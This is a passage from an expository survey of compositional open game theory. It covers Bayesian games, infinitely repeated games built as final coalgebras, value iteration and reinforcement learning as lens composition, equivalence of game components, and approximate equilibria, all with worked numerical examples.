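This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the agent's posterior. The strategy σ passes if, for every x that has positive probability, σ(x) maximises the expected payoff

Σ p(θ | x) · E[k(θ, α)], with the sum taken over θ,

among all distributions α on Y. The definition assumes that the agent starts from the correct joint distribution.

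Bolt and colleagues illustrate this with two coins with the same bias. Each lands on its favoured side 75% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. The agent sees how one coin lands and has to guess the result of the other, which is flipped in secret. A correct guess pays 1.

Both coins land heads with probability 9/16 if they favour heads and 1/16 if they favour tails, which averages to 5/16. Heads then tails has probability 3/16 whichever side the coins favour, and so does tails then heads.

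| | Secret coin: heads | Secret coin: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen coin: heads** | 5/16 | 3/16 |
| **Seen coin: tails** | 3/16 | 5/16 |

After the agent sees heads, its posterior probability that the secret coin is heads is (5/16) / (5/16 + 3/16) = 5/8. Guessing the side that came up therefore wins 5/8 of the time. An agent who guesses that side with probability a wins with probability 3/8 + a/4, which is highest at a = 1, so the only optimal strategy is always to guess the side just seen. If the context kept only the separate distributions, it would describe two fair coins, and every guess would look equally good.

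The modeller could also include the direction of the bias in Θ. The table would then have more entries, but the agent's best guess would not change. Bolt and colleagues prove this in general. A proof is needed because contexts, like optics, have several equivalent descriptions.

Bayes' rule and maximisation appear only in the definition of the agent. The rules for joining components use neither, so a modeller could add agents who update their beliefs incorrectly or have aims other than maximisation without proving the laws of composition again.

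### Harsanyi's games of incomplete information

Economists already had a standard way to treat private information. In the late 1960s, John Harsanyi proposed turning a game in which players don't know all the facts into one that begins with a chance move. This move assigns each player a type, drawn from a joint distribution that all the players know, and each player sees only their own type. In an auction, a bidder's type could be how much the object is worth to them.

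A Bayesian game gives each player a set of types and a set of actions. It also has a joint distribution π over the types, and payoffs that may depend on all the types and actions. A strategy maps a player's own type to a distribution over actions. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player, whatever their type, can raise their expected payoff by choosing a different action, given what their type implies about the other players' types.

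Bolt and colleagues build a Bayesian game from open games. A component without players first draws the types. The agents then make their decisions in parallel, and each type is copied so that it reaches both its owner and the payoff function. The payoff function and a counit close the game. They prove that the composite has the same best-response relation as the original Bayesian game.

This construction can model the retailer who is unsure of a rival's price. Suppose each of the two retailers from earlier faces a price of 2 or 5, with probability 1/2 each, and sees only its own price. The rival plans to buy one unit at price 2 and none at price 5. When the first retailer sees a price of 2, its expected profits depend on how often the two prices are equal.

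| Probability that the prices are equal | Expected profit from one unit | Expected profit from two units |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| 3/4 | 2.875 | 2.75 |

When its price is low, the first retailer should buy two units if the prices are independent. If the prices usually agree, a low price suggests that the rival is buying too, so one unit is better. In both cases, this choice and buying one unit at price 5 form an equilibrium with the rival's plan. Each retailer's own price distribution is the same in both rows, so a theory that used only those distributions could not distinguish the rows.

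Chance can also help players coordinate. Two strangers who want to meet in New York miss each other half the time if each picks one of the two places at random. If a device flips one coin and sends both strangers the same message, "station" or "tower", following the message is an equilibrium, because each knows what the other has been told. The message does not change the payoffs. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and Bolt and colleagues point out that it is a special case of Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

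The paper also translates game trees that start with a chance move, provided the trees are balanced. All paths must have the same length, and all nodes at one level must belong to the same player and offer the same moves. Modellers can pad other trees with dummy moves, but Bolt and colleagues call this unsatisfactory. External choice, which handles uneven trees in the deterministic theory, is not yet well understood in the Bayesian one.

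They state that a translated tree keeps its best responses. This is correct if each player controls one level, but the conditions also allow a player to control several, and the translation then gives each level its own agent. For the person with two switches, setting both to L would again count as an equilibrium.

### Observations that never occur

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation, so it gives no posterior when that probability is zero. The Bayesian agent's test skips these observations, so a strategy may prescribe anything there.

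A game about education in an early version of the paper by Bolt and colleagues shows why this matters. An applicant is talented with probability 1/10 and knows whether they are talented. They decide whether to go to university, which teaches nothing useful and lowers an untalented applicant's payoff more than a talented one's. An employer sees only whether the applicant went, and chooses a high or low wage, wanting to pay the high wage only to talented people.

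Suppose the high wage is worth 2 more to the applicant than the low one, and going to university lowers the payoff of a talented applicant by 1 and of an untalented one by 3. The employer gets 1 for the right wage and 0 for the wrong one. Two of the equilibria are as follows.

| Talented applicant | Untalented applicant | Wage for graduates | Wage for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes to university | stays away | high | low |
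| stays away | stays away | low | low |

In the first equilibrium, a degree proves talent because it is too expensive for untalented applicants. In the second, nobody gets a degree, so the employer learns nothing about who is talented and pays the low wage, which is right nine times out of ten. A talented applicant who earned a degree would pay 1 and still receive the low wage.

The second equilibrium depends on the employer's plan for graduates, which the equilibrium test does not cover because no one graduates. The plan is doubtful, since even the high wage would not make a degree worthwhile for an untalented applicant. An employer who met a graduate could infer that the applicant was talented and offer the high wage, and talented applicants would then get degrees.

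Subgame perfection does not help here, because the employer cannot tell the two types apart and so no subgame starts at the employer's decision. Stronger concepts for such cases include perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium. These specify a belief for every observation, including those that never occur, and require each plan to be a best reply given that belief. They still allow the employer to pay graduates the low wage, which is a best reply if the employer believes that graduates are mostly untalented. If the employer could also turn applicants away, at a loss of 1 whatever their talent, no belief would justify turning graduates away, but that plan could still be part of an equilibrium of the Bayesian open game as long as nobody goes to university.

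Bolt and colleagues leave open whether such refinements can be made compositional. The test does cover a player's plan for any observation that has some chance of occurring. If one applicant in a thousand went to university by accident, the test would cover the employer's plan for graduates as strictly as the plan for everyone else.

### Random plans instead of random moves

Ghani, Kupke and colleagues instead keep each component's strategies, play function and coplay function deterministic, and use probability only in the equilibrium test. For each context, the test returns a set of distributions over strategy profiles. Utilities and coutilities must be values that can be averaged, such as numbers, but moves don't have to be.

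In G ⊗ H, each side must satisfy its own equilibrium condition, given the expected payoffs that result from the other side's distribution. Only independent combinations of the two distributions count, so G ⊗ H cannot represent the correlated messages to the two strangers. Ghani and colleagues list correlated equilibria among the concepts they have not yet captured.

In H∘G, G can now produce several states at random, but the test for H is defined for one state at a time. The paper extends the test to random states with a distributive law, a rule that converts a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. For each state, the modeller picks a distribution that passes H's test there, then averages these distributions using the probabilities of the states. Any such average is acceptable for H.

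One example is a market entry game in which two firms decide in turn whether to enter. A firm that enters alone gets 5, a firm that stays out gets 0, and if both enter, each loses 10. The second firm's component uses the conditioning operator, so its plan must be optimal after either move by the first firm. The only such plan is to do the opposite of the first firm. The first firm therefore gets 5 if it enters and 0 if it stays out, so it enters. This is the only equilibrium, and neither firm randomises in it.

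Conditioning makes the second test the same at every state, so the averaging has no effect in this example. Ghani and colleagues say they do not know what the construction does in general without conditioning. It can go wrong in the earlier example with two separate lines, where the player in line one gets 1 for matching an unseen move in line two. Suppose the player in line two gets the same payoff from both moves and picks L nine times out of ten.

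- **Each line assembled first.** The player in line one expects 0.9 from L and 0.1 from R, and has to pick L.
- **Each stage assembled first.** The test for the second stage runs separately after each of line two's moves. L is the good reply to L, and R is the good reply to R. Averaging gives L with probability 9/10 and R with probability 1/10, and the test accepts nothing else.

The second answer is not a best reply, since it matches only 82% of the time. The two assemblies also give different results, which breaks the interchange law that the paper says its games obey. In the Bayesian version, both assemblies treat line two's move as a hidden state, and the agent picks L.

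The two approaches also randomise at different points. A Bayesian agent has a behavioural strategy, X → Dist(Y), and randomises separately after each observation. The other approach uses mixed strategies in the strict sense, Dist(X → Y), where the player draws a complete plan at the start. If a retailer observes one of two prices and then chooses one of three quantities, a behavioural strategy is a pair of distributions over the three quantities, and a mixed strategy is one distribution over nine plans.

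The difference between mixed and behavioural strategies usually does not matter. For example, one retailer might flip a coin between two plans, one that buys two units at price 2 and one unit at price 5, and one that never buys. A second retailer might flip a coin between buying two units at price 2 only and buying one unit at price 5 only. Both retailers buy with probability 1/2 at each price. Since only one price ever arrives, nobody can tell them apart, and the same behavioural strategy describes both.

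Mixed and behavioural strategies can differ when a player acts twice without remembering the first move. With a mixed strategy, the player picks a whole plan at random, and can set two switches both to H or both to L, with probability 1/2 each, so that they always match. With a behavioural strategy, the player randomises at each switch separately, and with the same probabilities the switches match only half the time. Bolt and colleagues rely on the standard result that, under mild assumptions, both kinds of strategy lead to the same equilibria. They use behavioural strategies because these suit components that observe something before they act.

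### Statistical games

Toby St. Clere Smithe applied the same machinery to inference instead of strategy. *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (Smithe, 2021) shows that Bayesian updates compose by the lens pattern. The forward part of a Bayesian lens is a random process that turns causes into observations, and the backward part takes a prior and an observation and returns a posterior over the causes. To work back through a two-stage process, one infers the intermediate result from the observation, then the original cause from that result. A statistical game is a Bayesian lens with a function that scores how well the lens does in its context. *Compositional Active Inference I* (Smithe, 2022) uses these games to describe methods from maximum likelihood estimation to variational inference, which approximates posteriors that are too hard to compute exactly.

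## Games repeated many times or without end

A modeller should be able to build the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma from a single round and find its cooperative equilibria. Ghani and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by naming infinitely repeated games as an important class still to cover, though Ghani, Kupke and colleagues had already given a first construction of them in the paper that introduced the conditioning operator.

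### One round, then the rest

Let G be one round, with outcomes in a set Y. Playing G twice with plain ∘ is not enough, because the second round's strategy profile would be the same whatever happened in the first. The conditioning operator fixes this, since a profile of Y→H contains one profile of H for every outcome in Y. If H is whatever the players do after the first round, the whole game is

(Y→H)∘G.

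In the prisoner's dilemma, Y contains the four pairs of moves. The round G consists of the two suspects' decisions without a payoff table. The function k now takes the outcomes of all the rounds and returns one number for each player.

With two rounds, H is G itself, and there are 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 profiles. Suppose k adds up the payoffs from both rounds. In the second round, the players face the usual table plus a constant from the first round, so they defect after every outcome. This adds 1 to every payoff in the first-round table, so they defect there too. The same reasoning works for a hundred rounds, as long as the players know which round is the last, so cooperation requires a game without a last round.

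### The infinite game as the solution of an equation

After one round of an endless game, an endless game of the same kind remains. The infinite game, written G_ω, should therefore satisfy

G_ω ≅ (Y→G_ω)∘G,

where ≅ means that the two sides match part for part.

Equations like this can have several solutions. For a simpler example, suppose each element of a set Z consists of an element of Y followed by another element of Z. The set of all infinite sequences of elements of Y solves this equation, as do the set of sequences that eventually stop changing and the empty set. The set of all infinite sequences is special because any process that keeps producing elements of Y, one at a time, corresponds to exactly one sequence in it. Computer scientists call such a step-by-step process a coalgebra, and they call a coalgebra final if every coalgebra of the same kind has exactly one structure-preserving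 map to it.

For games, a coalgebra is a game H with a rule that splits each of its strategy profiles into a profile for the first round and a continuation for every outcome. The rule must agree with how H is played and turn equilibria into equilibria. For example, the two suspects can be described by two modes. In the friendly mode both cooperate, and they stay friendly only after (C, C), while in the hostile mode both defect and stay hostile. These descriptions determine a full plan for endless play. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues prove that every such H has exactly one structure-preserving map into G_ω, so G_ω is the final coalgebra.

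Its parts are as follows.

- **Strategy profiles** are functions σ from histories to Σ_G. A history is a finite list of past outcomes, and σ gives the profile for the next round after each one.
- **Play** starts with the profile for the empty history, adds its outcome to the history, looks up the next profile, and so on. The result is an infinite sequence, written P_ω(σ).
- **Coplay** returns the utility unchanged.
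- **Equilibrium** is defined through itself. Write σ_y for the plan that remains after a first outcome y. Then σ is in E_ω(k) exactly when σ's first-round profile is in E_G(y ↦ k(y, P_ω(σ_y))), and σ_y is in E_ω(k(y, −)) for every y in Y.

The first requirement tests the opening moves, given how play would continue after each outcome. The second applies the same definition to everything that could follow. Since E_ω appears on both sides, this is again an equation, and it has a useless solution in which no profile is ever an equilibrium. That solution is consistent because the second requirement then always fails.

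Ghani, Kupke and colleagues instead take the greatest solution, the one that accepts the most profiles. We can picture this as accepting every profile at first, then deleting those that fail in the first round, then those that fail after some first outcome, and so on. The equilibria are the profiles that are never deleted. So **σ is an equilibrium exactly when it passes the one-round test after every finite history**, including histories that never occur.

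### What the construction assumes

The round G must have type (1, R) → (Y, R) and must return its utility unchanged, so C(σ, r) = r. Because its input type is 1, no state, such as a bank balance or a stock of goods, carries over from one round to the next. A round also cannot add its own payoff to the utility it receives, or discount that utility.

Coplay has to be restricted because the value each round hands back depends on the value the next round hands back, without end, so the utility never enters at a definite point. If each round passes the value on unchanged, the equation for coplay requires only that the first round hand back whatever the second does. A function that always returns 0 satisfies this as well as one that returns the utility r. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues therefore require the infinite game to pass utility back unchanged too, which singles out one solution. They consider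 the loss small, since standard game theory has no coutility.

They also expect that adding a state will be straightforward, at least when all the games share one state space. A modeller can sometimes leave the state out. If the moves determine a firm's stock and everyone sees all the moves, strategies can depend on the stock through the history, and k can recompute the stock when calculating payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 survey, likewise treats repeated games as decision problems indexed by the history. Leaving out the state doesn't work if chance affects the stock, or if a player sees the stock but not how it came about.

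In return for these restrictions, the construction works for any payoff function on infinite sequences, so the modeller doesn't have to decide in advance how to combine the payoffs of infinitely many rounds.

### Cooperating until someone defects

Analyses of the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually discount future payoffs. A payoff received t rounds from now counts δᵗ times as much as one received now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. A constant payoff of 1 per round is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

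Suppose both players follow the friendly and hostile modes, so they cooperate until someone defects and defect from then on. Before any defection, a player compares

- cooperating, which brings 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ), and
- defecting, which brings 3 now and 1 in every later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. After a defection, the other player always defects, so defecting gives a payoff of 1 in the current round and cooperating gives 0. The plan is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the discount factor is at least 1/2.

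In the definition of E_ω, this comparison is the one-round test with the payoff function y ↦ k(y, P_ω(σ_y)). For δ = 0.6, this function gives the first player the following totals.

| First player's total | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **First player: D** | 4.5 | 2.5 |

With these totals, both (C, C) and (D, D) satisfy the Nash product's equilibrium condition. The component G is the same as in the one-shot dilemma, but the plan for later rounds has changed its context. At δ = 0.4, the entries for (C, C) and (D, C) become about 3.33 and 3.67, so (C, C) no longer satisfies the condition.

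The definition requires infinitely many tests, one for each history, but two are enough here. After a first outcome y, the remaining payoff function is δ times the original plus a constant, so comparisons between payoffs are unchanged. The remaining plan is always either the friendly mode or the hostile mode. If both modes pass their first test, and each leads only to itself or the other, neither is ever deleted. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues prove that, in general, if every member of a collection passes the first test and leads only to members of the collection, all the members are equilibria.

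Testing unreached histories makes a difference for tit-for-tat, another well-known plan, in which each player cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Along the actual path of play, it also passes when δ ≥ 1/2. Suppose, though, that δ = 0.6 and the second player defects once. Under tit-for-tat, the first player defects in response, and the two then take turns exploiting each other. The first player gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth about 4.69. Ignoring the defection and cooperating would restore (C, C) for good, worth 5, so the first player would rather not punish. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat passes every test only when δ is exactly 1/2.

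### What single changes can miss

The one-round test changes a player's move after one history and keeps the rest of the plan. In an infinite game, a player might gain only by changing infinitely many moves.

Suppose a single player chooses 0 or 1 in every round forever. The player earns 1 if the choices are all 1 from some round on, and 0 otherwise. Under the plan "always 0", switching to 1 for one round after any history still leaves an endless run of 0s, so the payoff stays 0. The plan therefore counts as an equilibrium of G_ω, although "always 1" would earn 1. This example does not come from Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, but it follows directly from their definition.

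The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma if the players care about their long-run average payoff instead of a discounted sum. Suppose both players cooperate in every round, whatever has happened before. A single defection changes one round out of infinitely many and leaves the average at 2, so this plan also passes the check against single deviations. But a player who defected in every round would average 3, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

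The one-round condition also appears in the study of games on graphs, where players take turns moving a token from point to point. In *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability*, Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2015) call a profile a very weak subgame perfect equilibrium if, after any history, no player can gain from a single change, and a weak one if no player can gain from finitely many changes. They prove that the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose some finite set of changes brings a gain, and take the smallest such set. The last change in it brings no gain at the point where the player makes it, so the player could drop it and lose nothing. This would leave a smaller profitable set, which is a contradiction.

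Infinitely many changes to a strategy can help a player even when no finite number does. In one example, two players take turns deciding whether to stop. Player 1 most wants player 2 to stop, and least wants the game to go on forever. Player 2 most wants it to go on forever, and least wants player 1 to stop. If player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops, no finite number of changes helps either of them, since player 2 could only delay the end. But player 2 would gain by never stopping. This game has no subgame perfect equilibrium.

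With discounting, a plan that passes all the one-round tests is a subgame perfect equilibrium, because the distant future matters very little. In the repeated dilemma, suppose a plan passes these tests, but switching to another plan after some history would gain a player 0.01. When δ = 0.6, everything after the next 13 rounds can change the player's total by at most 3 × 0.6¹³/0.4, which is just under 0.01. The player would therefore still gain by following the new plan for 13 rounds and then returning to the old one. Since this involves only finitely many changes, some single change would also bring a gain, so the original plan would fail a one-round test, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for smaller gains, using more rounds. Cooperating until someone defects is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2.

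Brihaye and colleagues prove more generally that the three notions coincide if a play's payoff is never higher than the limit of the payoffs of plays that match it for more and more rounds. Discounted sums meet this condition, but long-run averages do not. For the player choosing between 0 and 1, choosing 1 for any finite number of rounds and then 0 for ever earns 0, yet always choosing 1 earns 1.

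Abramsky and Winschel (2012), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, also define subgame perfection as the greatest solution of a one-move test. Instead of discounting, they require that play eventually ends from every point if everyone follows the strategy profile. In their simplest example, two players take turns, and whoever stops first gets 0 while the other gets 1. One subgame perfect equilibrium has the first player always stopping and the second always continuing.

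Brice (2026) notes in *The Weak Negotiation Function* that weak subgame perfect equilibria exist in every game whose payoffs do not depend on any finite opening stretch of play, whereas subgame perfect equilibria may not. Brice also proves that when payoffs are long-run averages, deciding whether a weak subgame perfect equilibrium exists with each player's payoff in a given range is NP-complete. A modeller who uses G_ω with average payoffs gets this weaker kind of equilibrium and has to check separately for endless deviations. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues left the exact link to subgame perfection for later work. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2023) apply final coalgebras directly to infinite game trees in *Infinite horizon extensive form games, coalgebraically*.

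### One decision-maker and a changing state

Unlike the iterated game, the theory of sequential decisions allows a state that carries over between rounds and rounds that alter the value they pass back. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, has a set X of states, a set A of actions, a function f that gives the next state and a function U that gives the reward for each round. A policy π: X → A assigns an action to each state. The aim is to maximise the sum of rewards, discounted by a factor β below 1 per round.

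Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, observe that a policy turns one round into a lens from (X, ℝ) to (X, ℝ), with

v(x) = f(x, π(x)) and u(x, r) = U(x, π(x)) + βr.

The state moves forwards. The value of the future comes back, and the lens discounts it and adds the current reward. A guess V: X → ℝ at the long-run value of each state is the payoff function at the right end. Joining the lens to V gives

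V′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βV(f(x, π(x))).

This update is called value improvement in dynamic programming, the classical method for such problems. Each repetition of the update adds another copy of the same round at the front.

A small example in the style of their gridworld is a corridor of four cells. The agent earns 1 for each round that starts in cell 1. Its policy is always to move towards cell 1 and stay there, and β = 1/2.

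| Rounds attached | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| limit | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The largest error halves with each round because the lens multiplies the value passed back to it by 1/2. The limit is the only value function that the update leaves unchanged. By contrast, the equation for the equilibria of G_ω has several solutions, so we have to choose one.

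Value improvement is exactly composition with a lens, as writing out the definitions shows. This also holds when the next state is random, if the lens is replaced by an optic that takes expectations on the way back. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto rely on textbook proofs for convergence. They did not know whether composing optics can always respect suitable distances and orderings, which would make these proofs part of the theory of optics. Neither this approach nor open games can handle continuous time, as in a game of pursuit, because composition joins separate steps.

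The second step of dynamic programming, policy improvement, replaces π with the policy that picks, in each state x, the action a that maximises U(x, a) + βV(f(x, a)). *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* shows that this step does not arise from composing with an optic, because a lens looks up V only at the state it outputs, while argmax needs V at the next state for every action. Open games likewise leave such comparisons to the equilibrium test. Value iteration alternates the two steps, so only one step in each cycle comes from composition.

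### Learning without knowing the rules

Reinforcement learning drops the assumption that the agent knows f and U. The agent keeps a table Q of estimated values for each state and action, and corrects it from experience. In the algorithm SARSA, the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r, reaches state s′ and picks its next action a′. It then moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Q(s, a) is 4, the reward is 1, Q(s′, a′) is 5 and γ is 0.9. The target is 5.5, so an agent that moves a tenth of the way there raises its estimate to 4.15.

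Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto express the target calculation as the backward part of a lens that takes the experience (s, a, r, s′, a′) as an extra input. This produces a proposed change to one entry of the table, which an ordinary function outside the lens applies. The table sits in a larger lens, whose forward part turns the table into a policy and whose backward part receives the corrections. Q-learning, a related algorithm, has the same structure but computes its target from the best action in the table, whatever the agent does next.

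They draw dynamic programming, learning from complete episodes and deep reinforcement learning in the same form, and take this as strong evidence that the approach is natural. The evidence is a common description of known algorithms, with no new algorithm and no new guarantee that an existing one learns well. They give representative examples of the updates they study but no general definition. They also call it very informal to treat a correction to one table entry like a gradient in a neural network.

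Learning also needs a loop, since each round's result becomes the next round's starting point. A CyberCat Institute post, *Iteration with Optics* (2024), says researchers had been handling this "only semi-formally for some time". Its solution adds a starting state and a rule that turns what comes back into the next input. Unlike G_ω, this describes a single run and does not test what the players would do after other histories.

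Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly continued these lines of research separately. Ghani lists Markov decision processes as another application of the 2025 theory of approximate equilibria. That theory requires lenses that never magnify differences in the values they pass back, and a discounted round meets this requirement. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes the categorical literature as "in principle" the natural setting for its results, but leaves the full categorical version to future work.

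Other researchers start from coalgebras instead of lenses. *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) uses final coalgebras to generalise the fixed points of dynamic programming. *Universal Decision Learners* (2026) derives the update for the best policy from a general construction in category theory. It notes that the construction alone does not provide a way to estimate values from data and does not limit the error. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) describes another line of work, which uses string diagrams to compose decision processes and two-player infinite games so that algorithms can verify them. One algorithm lists the simple strategies of each part separately, and a newer one for a related class of games avoids listing them.

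## Replacing one component by another

A modeller often wants to change one piece of a finished game. They might replace the retailer written by hand with the one assembled from a decision and an accounting lens, or replace exact figures for consumers' spending with rough ones. The first swap should change nothing and the second should change little, and they need different tests.

### Swaps that change nothing

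In the 2018 paper, Ghani and colleagues treat two open games G and G′ with the same ends as equivalent if a one-to-one matching between their strategy profiles preserves play, coplay and, in every context, best responses. The two versions of the retailer are equivalent in this sense.

An equivalent component G′ can replace a component G inside any larger game. A component affects its neighbours' contexts only through its play and coplay functions, which are the same for G and G′, so every other component keeps its context. The best responses are also the same, so G′ has the same equilibria as G in its own context. Ghani and colleagues state the result separately for ∘ and for ⊗, and applying the two cases repeatedly covers a game of any size.

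Closed games have only one context, so equivalence is a weak condition for them, and the closed prisoner's dilemma is equivalent to a game in which one player picks a number from 1 to 4 and receives it as a payoff. Replacing one with the other does no harm to a larger game, because nothing passes between a closed game and its surroundings, but it loses information about payoffs. In equilibrium, the lone player gets 4, the most the game offers, while the suspects get 1 each and could have had 2 each. Equivalence depends on best responses, not on payoffs, so an economist who wants to measure how much the suspects lose has to keep the original game.

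*The algebra of predicting agents* reports that composition does not preserve a weaker relation, which compares two open games only at their equilibria. Two games are related in this sense if, in every context, each equilibrium of one has a corresponding equilibrium in the other that produces the same move and the same coutility.

Replacing one component by another can fail, as the example of a messenger between the producer and the retailer shows. An ordinary messenger is a plain wire that passes the price on. A forecasting messenger decides in advance which price to report, and is in equilibrium exactly when the report is true. Both return the retailer's payment unchanged, and they behave the same way in equilibrium.

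Suppose the retailer plans to buy two units at price 2 and one at price 5. With the plain wire, the producer compares 4 with 5 and charges 5. With a forecaster who reports 2, the retailer buys two units at the reported price, so the producer gets 4 whatever price it charges. Charging 2 is then a best response, and it makes the report true. The forecaster therefore adds an equilibrium at price 2, with the same producer and the same plan for the retailer. The wire and the forecaster differ only when the producer charges a price other than the reported one, and the producer's choice depends on what happens in that case.

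### Strategies that differ in name only

Requiring strategies to match one to one can also be too strict. Suppose the retailer writes every order in either blue or black ink, and the colour makes no difference to anyone. The retailer now has 18 strategies instead of nine, so no one-to-one matching exists.

Bolt and colleagues therefore allow a strategy to have several partners. Every strategy on each side needs at least one partner, and whenever σ and τ are partners,

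- they give the same lens, and
- in every context, each best response to σ has a partner among the best responses to τ, and each best response to τ has a partner among those to σ.

They call such a relation a bisimulation. It covers the example of the two colours of ink, and their own example is a game with two copies of every strategy. They prove that if a game is built with ∘ or ⊗, replacing a component by a bisimilar one gives a game bisimilar to the original.

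However, bisimilar games can have different equilibria. In the closed game of matching pennies, the four pure profiles form a cycle of best responses, so there is no equilibrium. A closed game with a single strategy that is a best response to itself has one equilibrium. The relation that pairs this strategy with all four profiles is a bisimulation, because closed games have only one lens and every best response in one game is paired with a best response in the other.

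The gap arises because the definition requires τ to have a suitable best response but doesn't require that response to be τ itself. A modeller who cares about equilibria can close it by also requiring that, in every context, either both partners pass the equilibrium test or neither does. The retailer with two inks still meets this requirement. Composition preserves the stricter relation, because partners still give the same lenses and so don't change any other component's context.

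### Maps between open games

Some replacements preserve equilibria in one direction only. For two games G and G′ with the same ends, Hedges defines a map from G to G′ as a function on strategy profiles that preserves play and coplay and, in every context, sends best responses to best responses. Such a map sends each equilibrium of G to an equilibrium of G′, but G′ may also have other equilibria. Two games are equivalent exactly when some map between them has an inverse that is also a map.

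The conditioned retailer from the discussion of empty threats is an example of this if we compare equilibria instead of best responses. It differs from the copied decision only by its stricter test, so we get a map from the conditioned retailer to the copied decision by leaving every plan unchanged.

Hedges proves that maps combine under ∘ and ⊗, so this map extends to the whole game with the producer. It sends the only equilibrium of the game with the conditioned retailer, a price of 5 and the plan (2, 1), to one of the four Nash equilibria. There is no map in the other direction, because it would have to preserve play and so leave each plan unchanged, but the plan to refuse at price 5 can be an equilibrium only in the copied version.

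Taking moves away from a player does not produce a map. Suppose a contract forbids the retailer to buy two units. At price 2, the restricted retailer does best by buying one. The same plan is not optimal for the unrestricted retailer, which would earn 5 instead of 4 by buying two.

When the ends differ, a map must also translate between them. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues translate moves in the same direction as strategies, which suits repeated games. For instance, the friendly and hostile modes of the two suspects unfold into endless sequences of moves. Hedges instead uses lenses that point in the opposite direction to the map. Mapping a retailer who reads prices in dollars to one who reads them in euros, for example, requires a lens that turns euros into dollars. Hedges's version makes external choice a standard construction of category theory and yields the states that pick out subgame perfect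 equilibria.

Hedges concluded in 2017 that there is probably no single right notion of map between open games, but expected all reasonable notions to agree when the games have the same ends. Ghani has since used maps that do not agree with the others in that case. If such a map from G to G′ sends a strategy to an equilibrium of G′, the strategy must be an equilibrium of G. The theory of approximation motivated this change.

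### Optimal for a nearby payoff function

Payoffs in a real model are estimates, so a modeller may want to know which strategies would be optimal if the true payoffs were slightly different. Two payoff functions are within ε of each other if their values differ by at most ε at every move. When a value is a list of payoffs, this bound applies to each entry.

For an open game G, Ghani defines an open game T_εG with the same strategies, play and coplay. A strategy σ is an equilibrium of T_εG in the context (x, k) exactly when it is an equilibrium of G in (x, k*) for some k* within ε of k.

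Game theorists more often measure how much a player gives up. A move is ε-optimal if its payoff is at most ε below the best available, and ε-argmax returns all such moves. For a payoff maximiser, the two ideas differ by a factor of two:

T_ε(argmax) = 2ε-argmax.

To prove one half, suppose x is the best move for some k* within ε of k. Then for every other move y,

k(x) ≥ k*(x) − ε ≥ k*(y) − ε ≥ k(y) − 2ε.

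For the other half, suppose the payoff of x under k is at most 2ε below the best payoff. Raising the payoff of x by ε and lowering all the others by ε gives a function within ε of k for which x is a best move.

Ghani proves the first half, then raises only the chosen move's payoff, which shows that ε-argmax lies inside T_ε(argmax). Lowering the other moves' payoffs as well gives the equality. Both constructions must distinguish the chosen move from the rest, which a computer can always do when there are finitely many moves.

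In the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect who cooperates gets exactly 1 less than by defecting, whatever the other suspect does. At ε = 1/2, both moves therefore pass in every context, and all four profiles are approximate equilibria. At any smaller ε, only (D, D) is. In matching pennies, all four pure profiles are also approximate equilibria at ε = 1/2, but none are at any smaller ε.

The definition of an approximate equilibrium limits how much payoff a player gives up, but not how far the player's move is from the best move. An approximate equilibrium can therefore be far from every exact one, or exist where there is no exact one. Ghani first meant to measure the distance between moves, but found the mathematics worked less well.

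The retailer's empty threat to buy nothing at price 5 keeps the price at 2, but by the same calculation, carrying it out would cost the retailer 1. Now suppose the revenues from zero, one and two units are 0.5, 5.5 and 9 instead of 0, 6 and 9, so each changes by at most 1/2.

| Units bought | Estimated revenue | Nearby revenue | Nearby profit at price 2 | Nearby profit at price 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
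| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 5 | −1 |

Under the nearby revenues, refusing is as good as buying one unit at price 5, and two units are still best at price 2, so the plan (2, 0) is optimal at both prices and the threat is credible. A modeller who knows the revenues only to within 1/2 cannot rule out the low-price equilibrium. Errors smaller than 1/2 cannot make the threat credible, because closing the gap of 1 between refusing and buying one unit requires at least one of the two revenues to change by 1/2 or more.

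With tolerance 0, the approximation T₀G is G itself, and increasing ε never removes an equilibrium. Any equilibrium accepted after approximating twice, with tolerances ε and δ, is also accepted by a single approximation with tolerance ε + δ.

### Approximating the parts or the whole

A modeller can approximate an assembled game, or approximate its components and then assemble them. For simultaneous play, Ghani proves that the order does not matter:

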